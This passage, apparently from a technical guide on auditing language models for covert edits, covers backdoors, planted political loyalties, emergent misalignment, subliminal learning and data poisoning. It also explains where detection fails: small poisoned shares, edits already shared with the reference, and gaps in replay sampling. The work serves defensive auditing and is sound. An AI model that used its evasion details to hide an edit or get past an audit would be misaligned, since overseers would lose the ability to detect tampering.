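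### Smaller shares of tampered data

The main limit of the head-to-head test is that tampered examples made up between 20% and 50% of each model's training data. In a real attack, tampered examples might be a small fraction of a large, legitimate update, whose stronger directions could hide the edit. The researchers didn't test how quickly the ranks get worse as the share of tampered examples shrinks.

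They also used one model size and one training run per backdoor, and they advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. The number of target words varied from one to fifteen, which slightly favors the longer lists. The best of fifteen random words would rank about 4,500th on average, and a single random word about 36,000th. Luck therefore can't explain a rank of 7, but it makes ranks in the thousands hard to compare.

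*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) tested output comparison with much less tampered data, only 1% to 5% of the training set. The tampered models insert an attacker's chosen content whenever they do a particular kind of task, such as writing a short verse. For each of 141 kinds of task, the auditor measures how far the suspect model's next-token probabilities differ from the reference's. Both models then write 90 replies per task for the three tasks with the largest differences. The method raises an alarm if some phrase appears in at least 60% of the suspect's replies, is absent from the reference's and doesn't just repeat the prompt.

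The method named the right task for 56 of 108 tampered versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In about half of the 108 models, the planted content rarely appeared. Among the 53 where it appeared in at least 60% of replies, the method was right 45 times. It also flagged one of 30 clean fine-tunes, because that model had learned to use the phrase "make sure" when summarizing dialogues. When the researchers stopped removing phrases that the reference also used, the second stage caught 107 of the 108 tampered models but also raised false alarms on 28 of the 30 clean ones.

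Skipping the first stage and testing all 141 tasks was much worse. It flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the 108 tampered ones. False alarms accumulate when an auditor runs many tests and counts any success. If each task had a 0.85% chance of a false alarm and the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one in 141 would be 1 − 0.9915¹⁴¹, or about 70%. An auditor who checks thousands of features, directions or tokens faces the same problem on a larger scale.

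Additional legitimate training also made the edits harder to detect. Sun and colleagues retrained 12 of the tampered models with honest examples from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20. The right task then usually fell out of the top three, and the method found it for at most two of the 12 models, compared with eight before. Sending ten tasks to the second stage instead of three brought the number back to eight without any false alarms, but took about three times the resources. Testing more tasks can therefore recover some sensitivity, though on other clean models a shortlist of ten raised false alarms that a shortlist of three did not.

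### How often an alarm is right

Even a good method gives mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Assume that one update in 1,000 contains a covert edit, and that a method detects 90% of tampered updates and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 updates, 100 are tampered, and the method flags 90 of these. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. So 90 of the 5,085 alarms are right, or about 1.8%. As a formula,

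P(tampered | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.018.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computer systems for intruders, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. The same is true here. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would make 2.0% of alarms correct, while instead cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would make 47% correct.

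Nobody has measured false alarm rates that low for checkpoint comparison. To be 95% sure that a rate is below 0.1%, a researcher would need to test about 3,000 clean models and get no false alarms. Sun and colleagues tested 78 clean models, which is a lot for this field, and Petrowitsch and colleagues had six controls.

The one-in-1,000 figure is also an assumption, since no one knows how common covert edits are. The auditor should adjust it to the case. If the access logs show an unexplained write to the weight storage, the auditor might put the chance of tampering at one in 20 before running any tests. The same alarm would then be right about 49% of the time.

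Additional tests help if they make different mistakes. After the first alarm, a second alarm from a test with the same 90% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate would raise the probability from 1.8% to about 24%, provided the two tests' errors were independent. Often they aren't independent. For example, the fully fine-tuned compliance control set off both weight comparison and Diff Mining because its refusals really had changed. A positive result is much stronger evidence if the check almost never gives one on a clean model. If a check detected 90% of edits with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a positive result would raise the probability from 1.8% to 94%. The checks that come closest to this make the suspected behaviour appear or disappear on demand.

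### Declared changes and candidate triggers

The easiest check is to compare the findings with the supplier's list of declared changes. The auditor should get that list before showing the supplier any findings, because a supplier who has seen a word list can easily think up an innocent reason for it. If the supplier declares that it fine-tuned the model on hospital notes, medical vocabulary needs no further explanation. More frequent mentions of one drug company might, although the notes may mention its products often. The auditor can check this with a matched control trained on the declared notes. If the control also mentions the company more often, the notes explain the increase, and the auditor can read them to see whether someone planted the name there. If it doesn't, the auditor has reason to investigate the increase further.

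When the lead is a possible trigger, the auditor tries it on both models. Let S₁ and S₀ be how often the suspect shows the behaviour with and without the candidate in the prompt, and R₁ and R₀ the same rates for the reference. The effect to look for is

(S₁ − S₀) − (R₁ − R₀).

If a word raises compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 60% in the suspect and from 2% to 5% in the reference, the effect is 58 − 3 = 55 percentage points. The reference is necessary because some phrases make almost any model misbehave, and a jailbreak that works on both models is not evidence of an edit. The auditor then has to repeat the test on new prompts, because when many words are tested, a few will pass by chance.

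This kind of test works well when the auditor knows what behaviour to look for. *ToxScreen* (2026) presents about 800 backdoored models and compares ways to find their triggers. It reports that an auditor can recover the planted trigger wherever the backdoor works by ranking candidate tokens on how often each one causes the behaviour, but that methods that search for a trigger by optimizing the prompt fail.

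The results are much weaker when the behaviour to look for is unknown. Petrowitsch and colleagues added every token in the vocabulary to three harmless prompts and measured how far the suspect's first answer token moved from the reference's. This found the trigger only in the fully fine-tuned compliance model, where it ranked second, compared with 19,424th in that model's control. The reading matrices, which were used to rank words by what the model had learned to detect, put the trigger first in both models, so they could not distinguish the two as the test of the word's effect did.

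### Steering: the persona features

The lead may instead be a direction in the activations or a learned feature. The auditor can add the direction to the reference's activations to see whether the behaviour appears, and remove it from the suspect's to see whether the behaviour stops. Removing it, or ablation, means replacing each activation h by

h − (h · d) d / ‖d‖²,

which leaves no component along d. Subtracting a multiple of d is a rougher way to do the same thing.

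Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used this approach in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow subject makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to questions about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct answers in the same subjects. Those models, in effect matched controls, stayed well behaved, which ruled out the subjects as the cause.

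To find what had changed inside the fine-tuned models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer's activations on pre-training text. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misbehaviour, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then added each feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations and measured how much it misbehaved, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of the replies became incoherent. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect. Adding these directions made the original model misbehave, and subtracting them from the misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour. An auditor who had stopped at the list of 1,000 would have been left mostly with features that have little effect on misbehaviour.

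The strongest feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several of the other features concern sarcasm. The researchers think the original model had learned such characters from its pre-training text. Wrong answers are typical of these characters, so fine-tuning on them strengthened the characters and brought out their other habits too. No single feature explained everything. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase its factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did increase them.

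The feature could also give an early warning. In mixtures of good and bad training data, it became clearly more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the researchers' test still found 0% misbehaviour. The test began to show misbehaviour at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later reported similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases and returned misaligned ones almost to normal.

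Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively easy case for an auditor. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could produce it without much sampling, and had a set of prompts for it. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so the change was prominent. When they dropped the misbehaviour prompts and instead ranked the features by how much they rose on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But to decide which of the 100 mattered, an auditor would need some way to measure the misbehaviour, and auditors usually don't have one for a secret loyalty.

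Steering can also produce false confirmations, because a large enough push in almost any direction disturbs a model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore requires a control that repeats each intervention with the same number of random directions. The study takes its persona directions from a model that has not yet been misaligned, which makes it harder to dismiss them as a description of the damage misalignment caused. An auditor can similarly look for a candidate direction in the reference model before steering the suspect model with it.

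### Restoring the reference part by part

If the auditor has both sets of weights, there is a more direct intervention. Copying the reference's weights into the suspect, one block of layers at a time, shows which part of the change the behaviour depends on. With a backdoor in a 32-layer model, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Harmful requests it complies with when triggered |
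|---|---|
| Suspect | 95% |
| Suspect with the reference's layers 1–16 | 93% |
| Suspect with the reference's layers 17–32 | 4% |
| Reference with the suspect's layers 17–32 | 88% |
| Reference | 1% |

The behaviour depends on the changes in layers 17 to 32, and those changes alone are nearly enough to produce it. The auditor can then keep halving that range and testing again, reaching a single layer after five rounds in total. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses the same kind of swap on smaller components. It copies each one from a fine-tuned model into its base and measures how much of the gap between the two models the copy closes. Components can't always be separated cleanly, because several units in some attention blocks share one matrix, and replacing it changes all of them.

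Halving works well for an edit in one place, such as a changed fact. After a full fine-tune, both halves may carry part of the behaviour, and restoring either one may weaken it without removing it. In that case, the auditor can learn more by restoring each layer separately and seeing which have the largest effect. Restoring a block may also break the model, since layers that trained together may not work well with layers from another checkpoint. Before concluding anything from a missing behaviour, the auditor should check that each mixed model still does ordinary tasks about as well as the suspect model.

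### Behaviour or goal

Confirmation shows that an undisclosed behaviour exists and which part of the change produces it. That is enough reason to reject an update. But confirmation doesn't show that the model is pursuing a goal, and a model with a goal may act on it in ways nobody has tested.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for attributing goals to AI agents. A model that fails to reach a goal may simply lack the ability, and one with a hidden goal may behave well while that is useful to it. Their experiments show that an apparently purposeful act can be misleading. A language model had to find its way through a grid to a target square. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key first, which looks like planning. When the researchers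 removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. When there were two equally short routes to the target and a useless key lay on one of them, it picked up the key 67% of the time, so some of its interest in keys was attraction to an object that usually matters.

A better test is to vary whether the act is useful and check whether the model's behaviour changes with it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. Eight versions of every task varied, among other things, whether the rules allowed the shortcut, whether it helped, and whether the official procedure worked. The models took shortcuts or similar actions in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the ordinary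 version, while telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect. The researchers caution that an action by itself doesn't show why the model chose it.

An auditor could adapt this design to test for a suspected loyalty. If a model seems to favour one company when it advises on contracts, a fixed habit would lead to different test results than an aim to benefit that company.

| Change to the test | If it is a fixed habit | If the model aims to help the company |
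|---|---|---|
| The company no longer sells the product | It may still recommend the company | It stops, or finds another way to help |
| The model can't recommend a supplier but can set the selection criteria | Nothing happens | The criteria suit the company |
| A recommendation would embarrass the company | It still recommends the company | It holds back |
| A rival takes the company's place in the documents | It may favour the rival | It doesn't favour the rival |

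The auditor has to run the same tests on the reference model, since an ordinary model may also favour a well-known company. No single test is conclusive, and a model with a dozen memorized habits could pass several, so the auditor should include situations the edit's author would not have thought to cover.

Existing loyalty models provide an example of partial evidence. Lamerton and Roger's models showed the loyal behaviour in at most 1 in 100 test conversations that named a different politician, so the models had learned whom to favour. A less selective version showed it in 19 of 100 such conversations, mostly for politicians similar to the intended one. It may have learned loyalty to a political camp, which an auditor would miss by testing only one name. But the models always showed loyalty in the same way, by encouraging a user who already held extreme views. That looks more like a learned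 response to a situation than a search for opportunities.

The amount of training behind a difference may eventually offer another clue. Lamerton and Roger also trained a simple backdoor that gives a fixed reply to a fixed phrase, and it needed less than a sixtieth as many examples as the loyalty. This fits the conjecture that goals take more training than fixed responses, though it is only one comparison.

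Evidence from inside the model could support a goal more strongly. If one direction were active when the suspect model wrote procurement criteria, summarized news about the company and reviewed a rival's code, and ablating it removed the bias from all three, a single goal would be a more likely explanation than three separate habits. The persona features come closest, because steering one changed the model's answers on many unrelated subjects. But a persona is a character with typical habits, and the researchers didn't show that it plans towards an outcome. Wang and colleagues also point out that poor-quality training data could cause the same misalignment by accident.

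If the evidence suggests an isolated behaviour in one layer, restoring that layer and repeating the tests may be enough to repair the model. If it suggests a broader aim, discarding the whole update and returning to the trusted checkpoint is safer, because the auditor can't list everything the aim might lead to.

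## When the reference may carry the same edit

Returning to a trusted checkpoint repairs a model only if that checkpoint is clean, and every comparison so far has relied on the same assumption. Suppose a model starts with weights W₀. Someone adds an edit e before the developer saves the reference, and the developer later adds a legitimate update u. Then

W(reference) = W₀ + e,

W(suspect) = W₀ + e + u,

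ΔW = u.

If the reference and the suspect carry the same edit, it cancels exactly when their weights are subtracted. In the earlier example with six weights, if the tampering had come before the release instead of after it, both copies would have −0.36 as their fifth weight and the difference there would be zero. Comparing replies has the same problem, because both models act on the same loyalty. Further training may weaken an older edit, so an auditor should look for behaviours that weakened between the reference and the suspect as well as those that strengthened. But the training may not affect the edit at all.

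### How two models come to share an edit

The edit may be older than the oldest saved copy. If someone poisoned a public base model's pretraining data, a company that fine-tunes the model has no earlier version to compare with.

Two unrelated models can also learn the same thing from the same poisoned text, since developers collect much of their data from the same public web. A small amount of text may be enough, as *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a few data points planted a backdoor. The two models' weights would have nothing in common, but their replies would agree on the planted behavior, so comparing the replies would not reveal it.

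The third route is distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs. If the teacher has a hidden loyalty, a filter might catch outputs that mention its beneficiary. But some traits pass to the student through outputs that never mention them.

### Subliminal learning

The model with a preference for cats that auditors examined with the Activation Difference Lens had trained only on lists of numbers, written by a teacher model with the same preference. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning, found that the student acquired the preference even after they filtered out every explicit reference to cats.

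A shared starting model makes this less mysterious. Let f(W) be a model's outputs on some text, such as a list of numbers. The teacher has weights W₀ + e and the student starts at W₀. For a small e, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Je, where J is the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If training reduces the squared difference between the two, the student's first step is

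step = η Jᵀ J e,

where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this step with the teacher's edit is η‖Je‖², which is never negative. So whatever the text is about, learning to match the teacher moves the student partly towards e, or at least not away from it. A student with a different starting point has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that a single direction in the activations accounts for most of the subliminal learning effect. Training shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as the instruction to love an animal had shifted the teacher's. Adding the student's direction to the untrained model reproduced the preference. The preference fell by over half when they replaced the student's component along that direction with the untrained model's. They think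 subliminal learning doesn't cross between models because each model represents concepts in its own way.

Later work showed that it sometimes does cross. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number lists from teachers that were related to them to varying degrees, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no preference. The table shows how many students named the teacher's preferred animal with a higher probability than every control did, and the median gain among those students.

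| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

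A shared starting model is therefore not necessary, but it makes the transfer much stronger with number lists. Sharing one seems to matter less when the student sees more than the teacher's text. Some developers have the student write passages and train it to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. With this method, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for identical models, and a fondness for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. An auditor who learns that a model trained on another company's probabilities should count the two models as related, however much their weights differ.

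The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on a teacher's numbers with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The model then mentioned wolves in 98% of replies to questions about its preferences when given the same prompt, but in 1% when given Qwen's usual prompt, so the system prompt worked much like a trigger. The transfer vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA. Tang's team got transfer with full fine-tuning, but in a model with only 160 million weights. Nobody has settled how far this applies to large commercial models, or to loyalties rather than favourite animals, though *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors passed between models this way.

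A teacher is therefore a poor reference for its own student, and so is another student of the same teacher. The student's base model, from before the distillation, is a much better reference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports identifying acquired traits directly from the student's LoRA update, using word directions calculated from the base model, without access to the teacher's data.

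### Dating an edit along a chain of checkpoints

If the developer kept many checkpoints, an auditor with a test for the edit can find where it was introduced. With 1,000 checkpoints, the auditor tests number 500 first and keeps halving the range, as in the search for an edited layer. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, about ten tests are enough to find two neighbouring checkpoints with the edit in only one of them. The clean one becomes the reference, so the comparison covers only a short stretch of training.

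The test has to be reliable, because one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half. If each test is right 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Running each test three times and taking the majority raises that to about 93% if the errors are independent. Repetition doesn't help if the test always misses a particular form of the edit. An auditor who suspects that something is wrong but has no test for it would have to examine all 999 neighbouring pairs.

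The search also relies on the edit happening at one point and persisting. If poisoned examples are scattered through the data, the behaviour may grow over hundreds of checkpoints, and the search finds only where it crossed the test's threshold. Tang's team found that very early checkpoints learned almost nothing from teachers, while later checkpoints of the same model readily picked up the same teachers' preferences. If poisoned text works similarly, the behaviour could first appear long after the first poisoned batch, so the auditor should read the training records from well before the date the search gives.

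A complete chain of checkpoints begins with a clean model, because random starting weights can't contain a loyalty. But that model can't write a sentence, so the difference between it and the suspect model includes everything the suspect model learned in training.

### A reference from another developer

A model from a different company, with different data and staff, is less likely to have the same edit. Its weights can't be subtracted from the suspect's, and the two models differ in almost everything. Crosscoders can still compare them, because they match features by when those features are active. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model.

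The models split text into different tokens, so the researchers matched stretches of text that meant the same in both. They recorded 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers. An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features, so they designed a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. Only A's features and the shared ones can be used to reconstruct A's activations, and likewise for B. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, it found more of the exclusive concepts than ordinary crosscoders did, but usually also reported more false ones.

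The method found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model's answers read like propaganda, and weakening it led Qwen to answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. GPT-OSS had one that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features, but not the copyright one.

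To check that a feature was exclusive to one model, they trained a linear map from that model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They steered the first model with the feature and the second with the mapped version, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the results from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, and all the features above scored 5, the maximum. This shows that the second model has no matching direction, but it could still have the concept, as Llama presumably does with party propaganda.

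Most features the method marked as exclusive had no meaningful connection to behaviour, and the results varied between training runs. The broad party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs, American exceptionalism in four, and the narrower features about topics such as Taiwan in two or three. An auditor looking for one planted loyalty would have to sort through thousands of exclusive features, most of them due to ordinary differences between two companies' data. The researchers recommend the method for screening, followed by steering and other tests.

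Their second comparison also shows how easily a reference can turn out to be related to the model being audited. The DeepSeek model had its own party-alignment feature, which they count as a replication. But DeepSeek built that model, Deepseek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, on Qwen3-8B. If an auditor had used it as an outside reference for Qwen, the feature might well have appeared as shared.

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small models that they had trained separately. An ordinary crosscoder labelled many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost unrelated, and they concluded that it overestimates what the models have in common. They may be right, but separately trained models have no common set of coordinates, so a truly shared feature could also point in unrelated directions. Testing what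 a feature does in each model, as the exclusivity score does, gives better evidence.

### Retraining and training records

If the edit came from data that the developer didn't disclose, the auditor could train a new model on the declared data and use that as the reference. The new model would lack the edit, but retraining a large model is seldom practical. Checking the records of the original run takes less compute. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the developer give the auditor a transcript containing the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints, and describe several ways to detect a false transcript.

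One test uses the fact that models briefly memorize what they have just read. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, the auditor calculates

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d,

where loss is the model's prediction error. If the held-out loss is 3.2 and the loss on the passage is 2.9, M is 0.3. On average, M is highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage and then declines. A developer who invents a checkpoint, or joins two different runs together, breaks this pattern. Checking 1% of the data was enough in their experiments, and they put the cost of their new tests at 1.3% of the original training compute.

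They also require the developer to derive the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the data order, from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character in one document changes the entire order, so a developer can't finish training and then look for an innocent dataset that fits the weights.

Undisclosed additions are harder to find, since the auditor can't test for memorization of passages nobody has revealed. The auditor can instead rerun a stretch of training from one checkpoint and see whether it leads to the next. In an experiment with GPT-2, this detected text added from another source that equaled 5% of a segment of about 490 million tokens. That is about 25 million tokens, far more than it takes to insert a backdoor. Choi and colleagues say their tests can't yet find small additions or inserted backdoors.

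Even an honest rerun of training may not match exactly if the auditor uses a different type of graphics chip, as *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) points out. The auditor therefore has to tolerate some mismatch, and a small edit can go unnoticed within that tolerance.

Donaghy and colleagues removed the tolerance by making training exactly reproducible. For OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, they fixed the order of every addition and made the random numbers depend only on the seed and position, so any training step gives the same bits on Nvidia chips, Apple chips or an ordinary processor. They published the pretraining data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Different people can each check a few steps, so nobody needs to repeat the whole run. If someone had added a single undisclosed document, the step that used it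 wouldn't reproduce. The training cost about five times as much as an optimized run, and it used less than a tenth of the data used for a comparable open model, which scores better.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies exact replay to cases where a company pays a provider to fine-tune a model. The provider records every step and seals the records with hashes, including one of the final weights. After the records are sealed, the auditor chooses steps at random and replays them. If the weight file is changed later, it will no longer match the final hash. To catch a change made during training, the auditor needs to select an affected step. If the auditor samples 10 of 200 steps, the chance of selecting a single bad step is 5%, and the chance of selecting at least one of ten bad steps is 41%. A 90% chance of selecting a single bad step would require a sample of 180 steps. The actual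 odds are somewhat better, because each replay starts from an earlier checkpoint and also covers the steps in between.

Xia's team tried to improve the odds by sampling more heavily from steps with unusual losses or weight changes. In 200-step runs on a 7-billion-weight model, the most unusual 15% of steps included 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of 15 where the provider had skipped the update. They didn't test secretly poisoned batches in live training. A poisoned batch designed to look ordinary might rank no higher than a skipped update, in which case replaying the whole run is safer. A full replay is practical for a short fine-tune but not for pretraining.

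Cryptography might eventually let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing the data. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proving training remains substantially harder than proving that a model gave a certain answer. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by proving claims about the finished checkpoint, on passages the auditor picks after the developer commits to the weights, but these proofs don't show where the weights came from.

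Even a perfect training record shows only that the declared data produced the model. If the declared data is poisoned, every step reproduces and every hash matches, and a model retrained on the same data would have the edit too. Someone still has to read the data, and even that may not be enough, because subliminal learning can pass on traits through data that looks unrelated to them.

### Trusting trust

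A similar problem arises with compilers, the programs that translate source code, which people can read, into the executable code that a computer runs. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described altering a C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password of his own. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made a second alteration that inserted both alterations whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source, and every later compiler built with the altered one would still have them. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself".

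Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for this. It needs a second, trusted compiler T, the source of the suspect compiler and the source of its parent, the compiler that supposedly built it. Often the parent is the same program. The auditor compiles twice:

stage 1 = the parent's source, compiled with T,

stage 2 = the suspect's source, compiled with stage 1.

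Stage 1 will usually differ from the real parent bit for bit, because T translates in its own way. But both are compiled from the same source, so they should produce the same executables from the same input, and Stage 2 should therefore be identical to the suspect. If the suspect contains a hidden alteration that T doesn't insert, Stage 2 and the suspect won't match. T may have other faults, as long as it doesn't have the same one. Wheeler proved under stated assumptions that a match means the suspect corresponds to its source. He demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted small Lisp compiler.

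Training data resembles source code, and the training software resembles the compiler. The analogy is close for a run like OPEN-1B's, where the result of every step is exactly reproducible. The library that makes the arithmetic reproducible is proprietary, and the auditor uses the same library to check the run, so a fault hidden in it could affect both the run and the check. Someone could write a second library that follows the same rules and see whether it gives the same bits, much as Wheeler used a second compiler.

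A teacher model that writes training data for its successor can pass on a trait that nobody can find by reading the data, much as Thompson's compiler passed on its backdoor. But the analogy fails when the auditor swaps in a second teacher to check the first. Stage 1 and its counterpart must behave the same if the compilers that built them are both correct. Two honest teachers will write different examples, so their students will end up with different weights, and the auditor will have no exact result to check against.

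The auditor can still compare behaviour. They could have an unrelated teacher answer the same prompts, train a second student on those answers from the same starting model, and look for traits that only the first student has. Experiments on subliminal learning already use control students in this way, but the researchers know which trait to test for, such as a preference for a particular animal, and the auditor does not.

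## When there is no reference at all

An auditor sometimes has only the suspect model. The supplier may not have named a base model, or the developer may have deleted its old checkpoints. The lineage tests are worth running first, because an undocumented model often descends from a public one. If they find no parent, the auditor can still run the model, record its activations and decompose its weights. The most successful tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tried on AuditBench needed no reference. But without an earlier copy, it is harder to tell whether a strange reply comes from an edit, a training accident or something the developer wanted.

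### Scanning for signs of a backdoor

In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that looks for backdoors using only the suspect model's files. It works without training or prior knowledge of the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) based it on three signs that their backdoored models shared.

The most useful sign is memorization. When the researchers gave a backdoored model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it wrote a likely user message, often one of the poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than harmless ones.

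Triggers also change how the model processes a prompt. Attention weights set how much each token draws on each earlier token. The trigger's tokens drew mostly on one another, and the rest of the prompt drew very little on the trigger, as if the model handled it separately. The trigger also made the reply more predictable. Part of a trigger was often enough to set off the behaviour. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

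The scanner has the suspect write 510 passages from that opening marker, using different sampling settings, and collects the strings that keep recurring. It cuts these into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p. Its score is

score(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)].

A is the attention that the prompt's tokens give to x, H is mainly the entropy of the reply, and D is the log-probability that the model, with x present, gives to the reply it would have written without x. The researchers chose the weights γ, δ and ζ. A low score means that the prompt's tokens give x little attention, but the reply with x present is predictable and unlike the usual one. The scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on more prompts. It raises an alarm if one of them makes the replies much more alike, or more than doubles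 the rate of security holes in code the model writes.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 of these and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that repeat a fixed hateful phrase and five of the six that write insecure code. For one of those five, it found a working trigger that didn't resemble the real one. It missed some models because the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings, and others because the trigger wasn't among the ten best candidates. BAIT, an earlier scanner that reconstructs the hidden reply instead of the trigger, detected fewer models in each of the three model families where it finished in time.

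The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. Even at a rate of 1%, only about 8% of its alarms would be correct if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor. Its false alarms are easier to deal with than those of most comparison methods, because each alarm comes with a candidate trigger that the auditor can test.

Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply, may miss other kinds of backdoor, and should be one part of a larger defence. Its last step checks only for replies that become alike or code that becomes less secure. An auditor could add other checks, but each would also require a guess about the behaviour. A loyalty that depends on the situation has no fixed phrase to recover and no fixed reply.

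Memorization may also be weaker in other backdoors. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) made backdoors that respond to the meaning of a message instead of an exact string. When they tried the scanner on one of these, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorized its poisoned examples.

Triggers of this kind are hard to recover even when the auditor already knows the hidden action. In this setting, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the situation that sets off the action, such as the year being 2028. They searched for vectors that make the model take the action, then compared these with the features of a sparse autoencoder. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger, something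 none of Goel and colleagues' adapters did. But the training works backwards from the misaligned outputs, so the auditor would presumably need some idea of what those are.

### Decomposing the suspect's own weights

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their weight monitor without a reference. They decomposed the suspect's writing matrices instead of ΔW and set the alarm ranges to flag about 10% of ordinary conversations. The results varied enormously across the five models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning, where the version with a reference had caught at least 98.7% of triggered requests.

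| Model | Triggered requests flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 41% | 45% |
| 4 | 6% | 43% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Flagging conversations at random would have worked slightly better on model 1. An auditor with an unfamiliar model can't tell in advance whether it will behave like model 1 or model 2.

Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that, without a reference, a model's random starting weights obscure later changes. In the earlier example, a change of strength 0.30 was easy to see because honest training had added no part stronger than about 0.013. But the matrix itself might have weights of about 0.01 in size. If they were random, its strongest part would have a strength of about 1.3, and roughly 2,900 of its 4,096 parts would be stronger than 0.30. A monitor that keeps only the 20 strongest parts would miss the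 edit.

Edits to single facts are an exception, since Youssef and colleagues could often name the false answer from the edited matrix alone.

### Stand-in references

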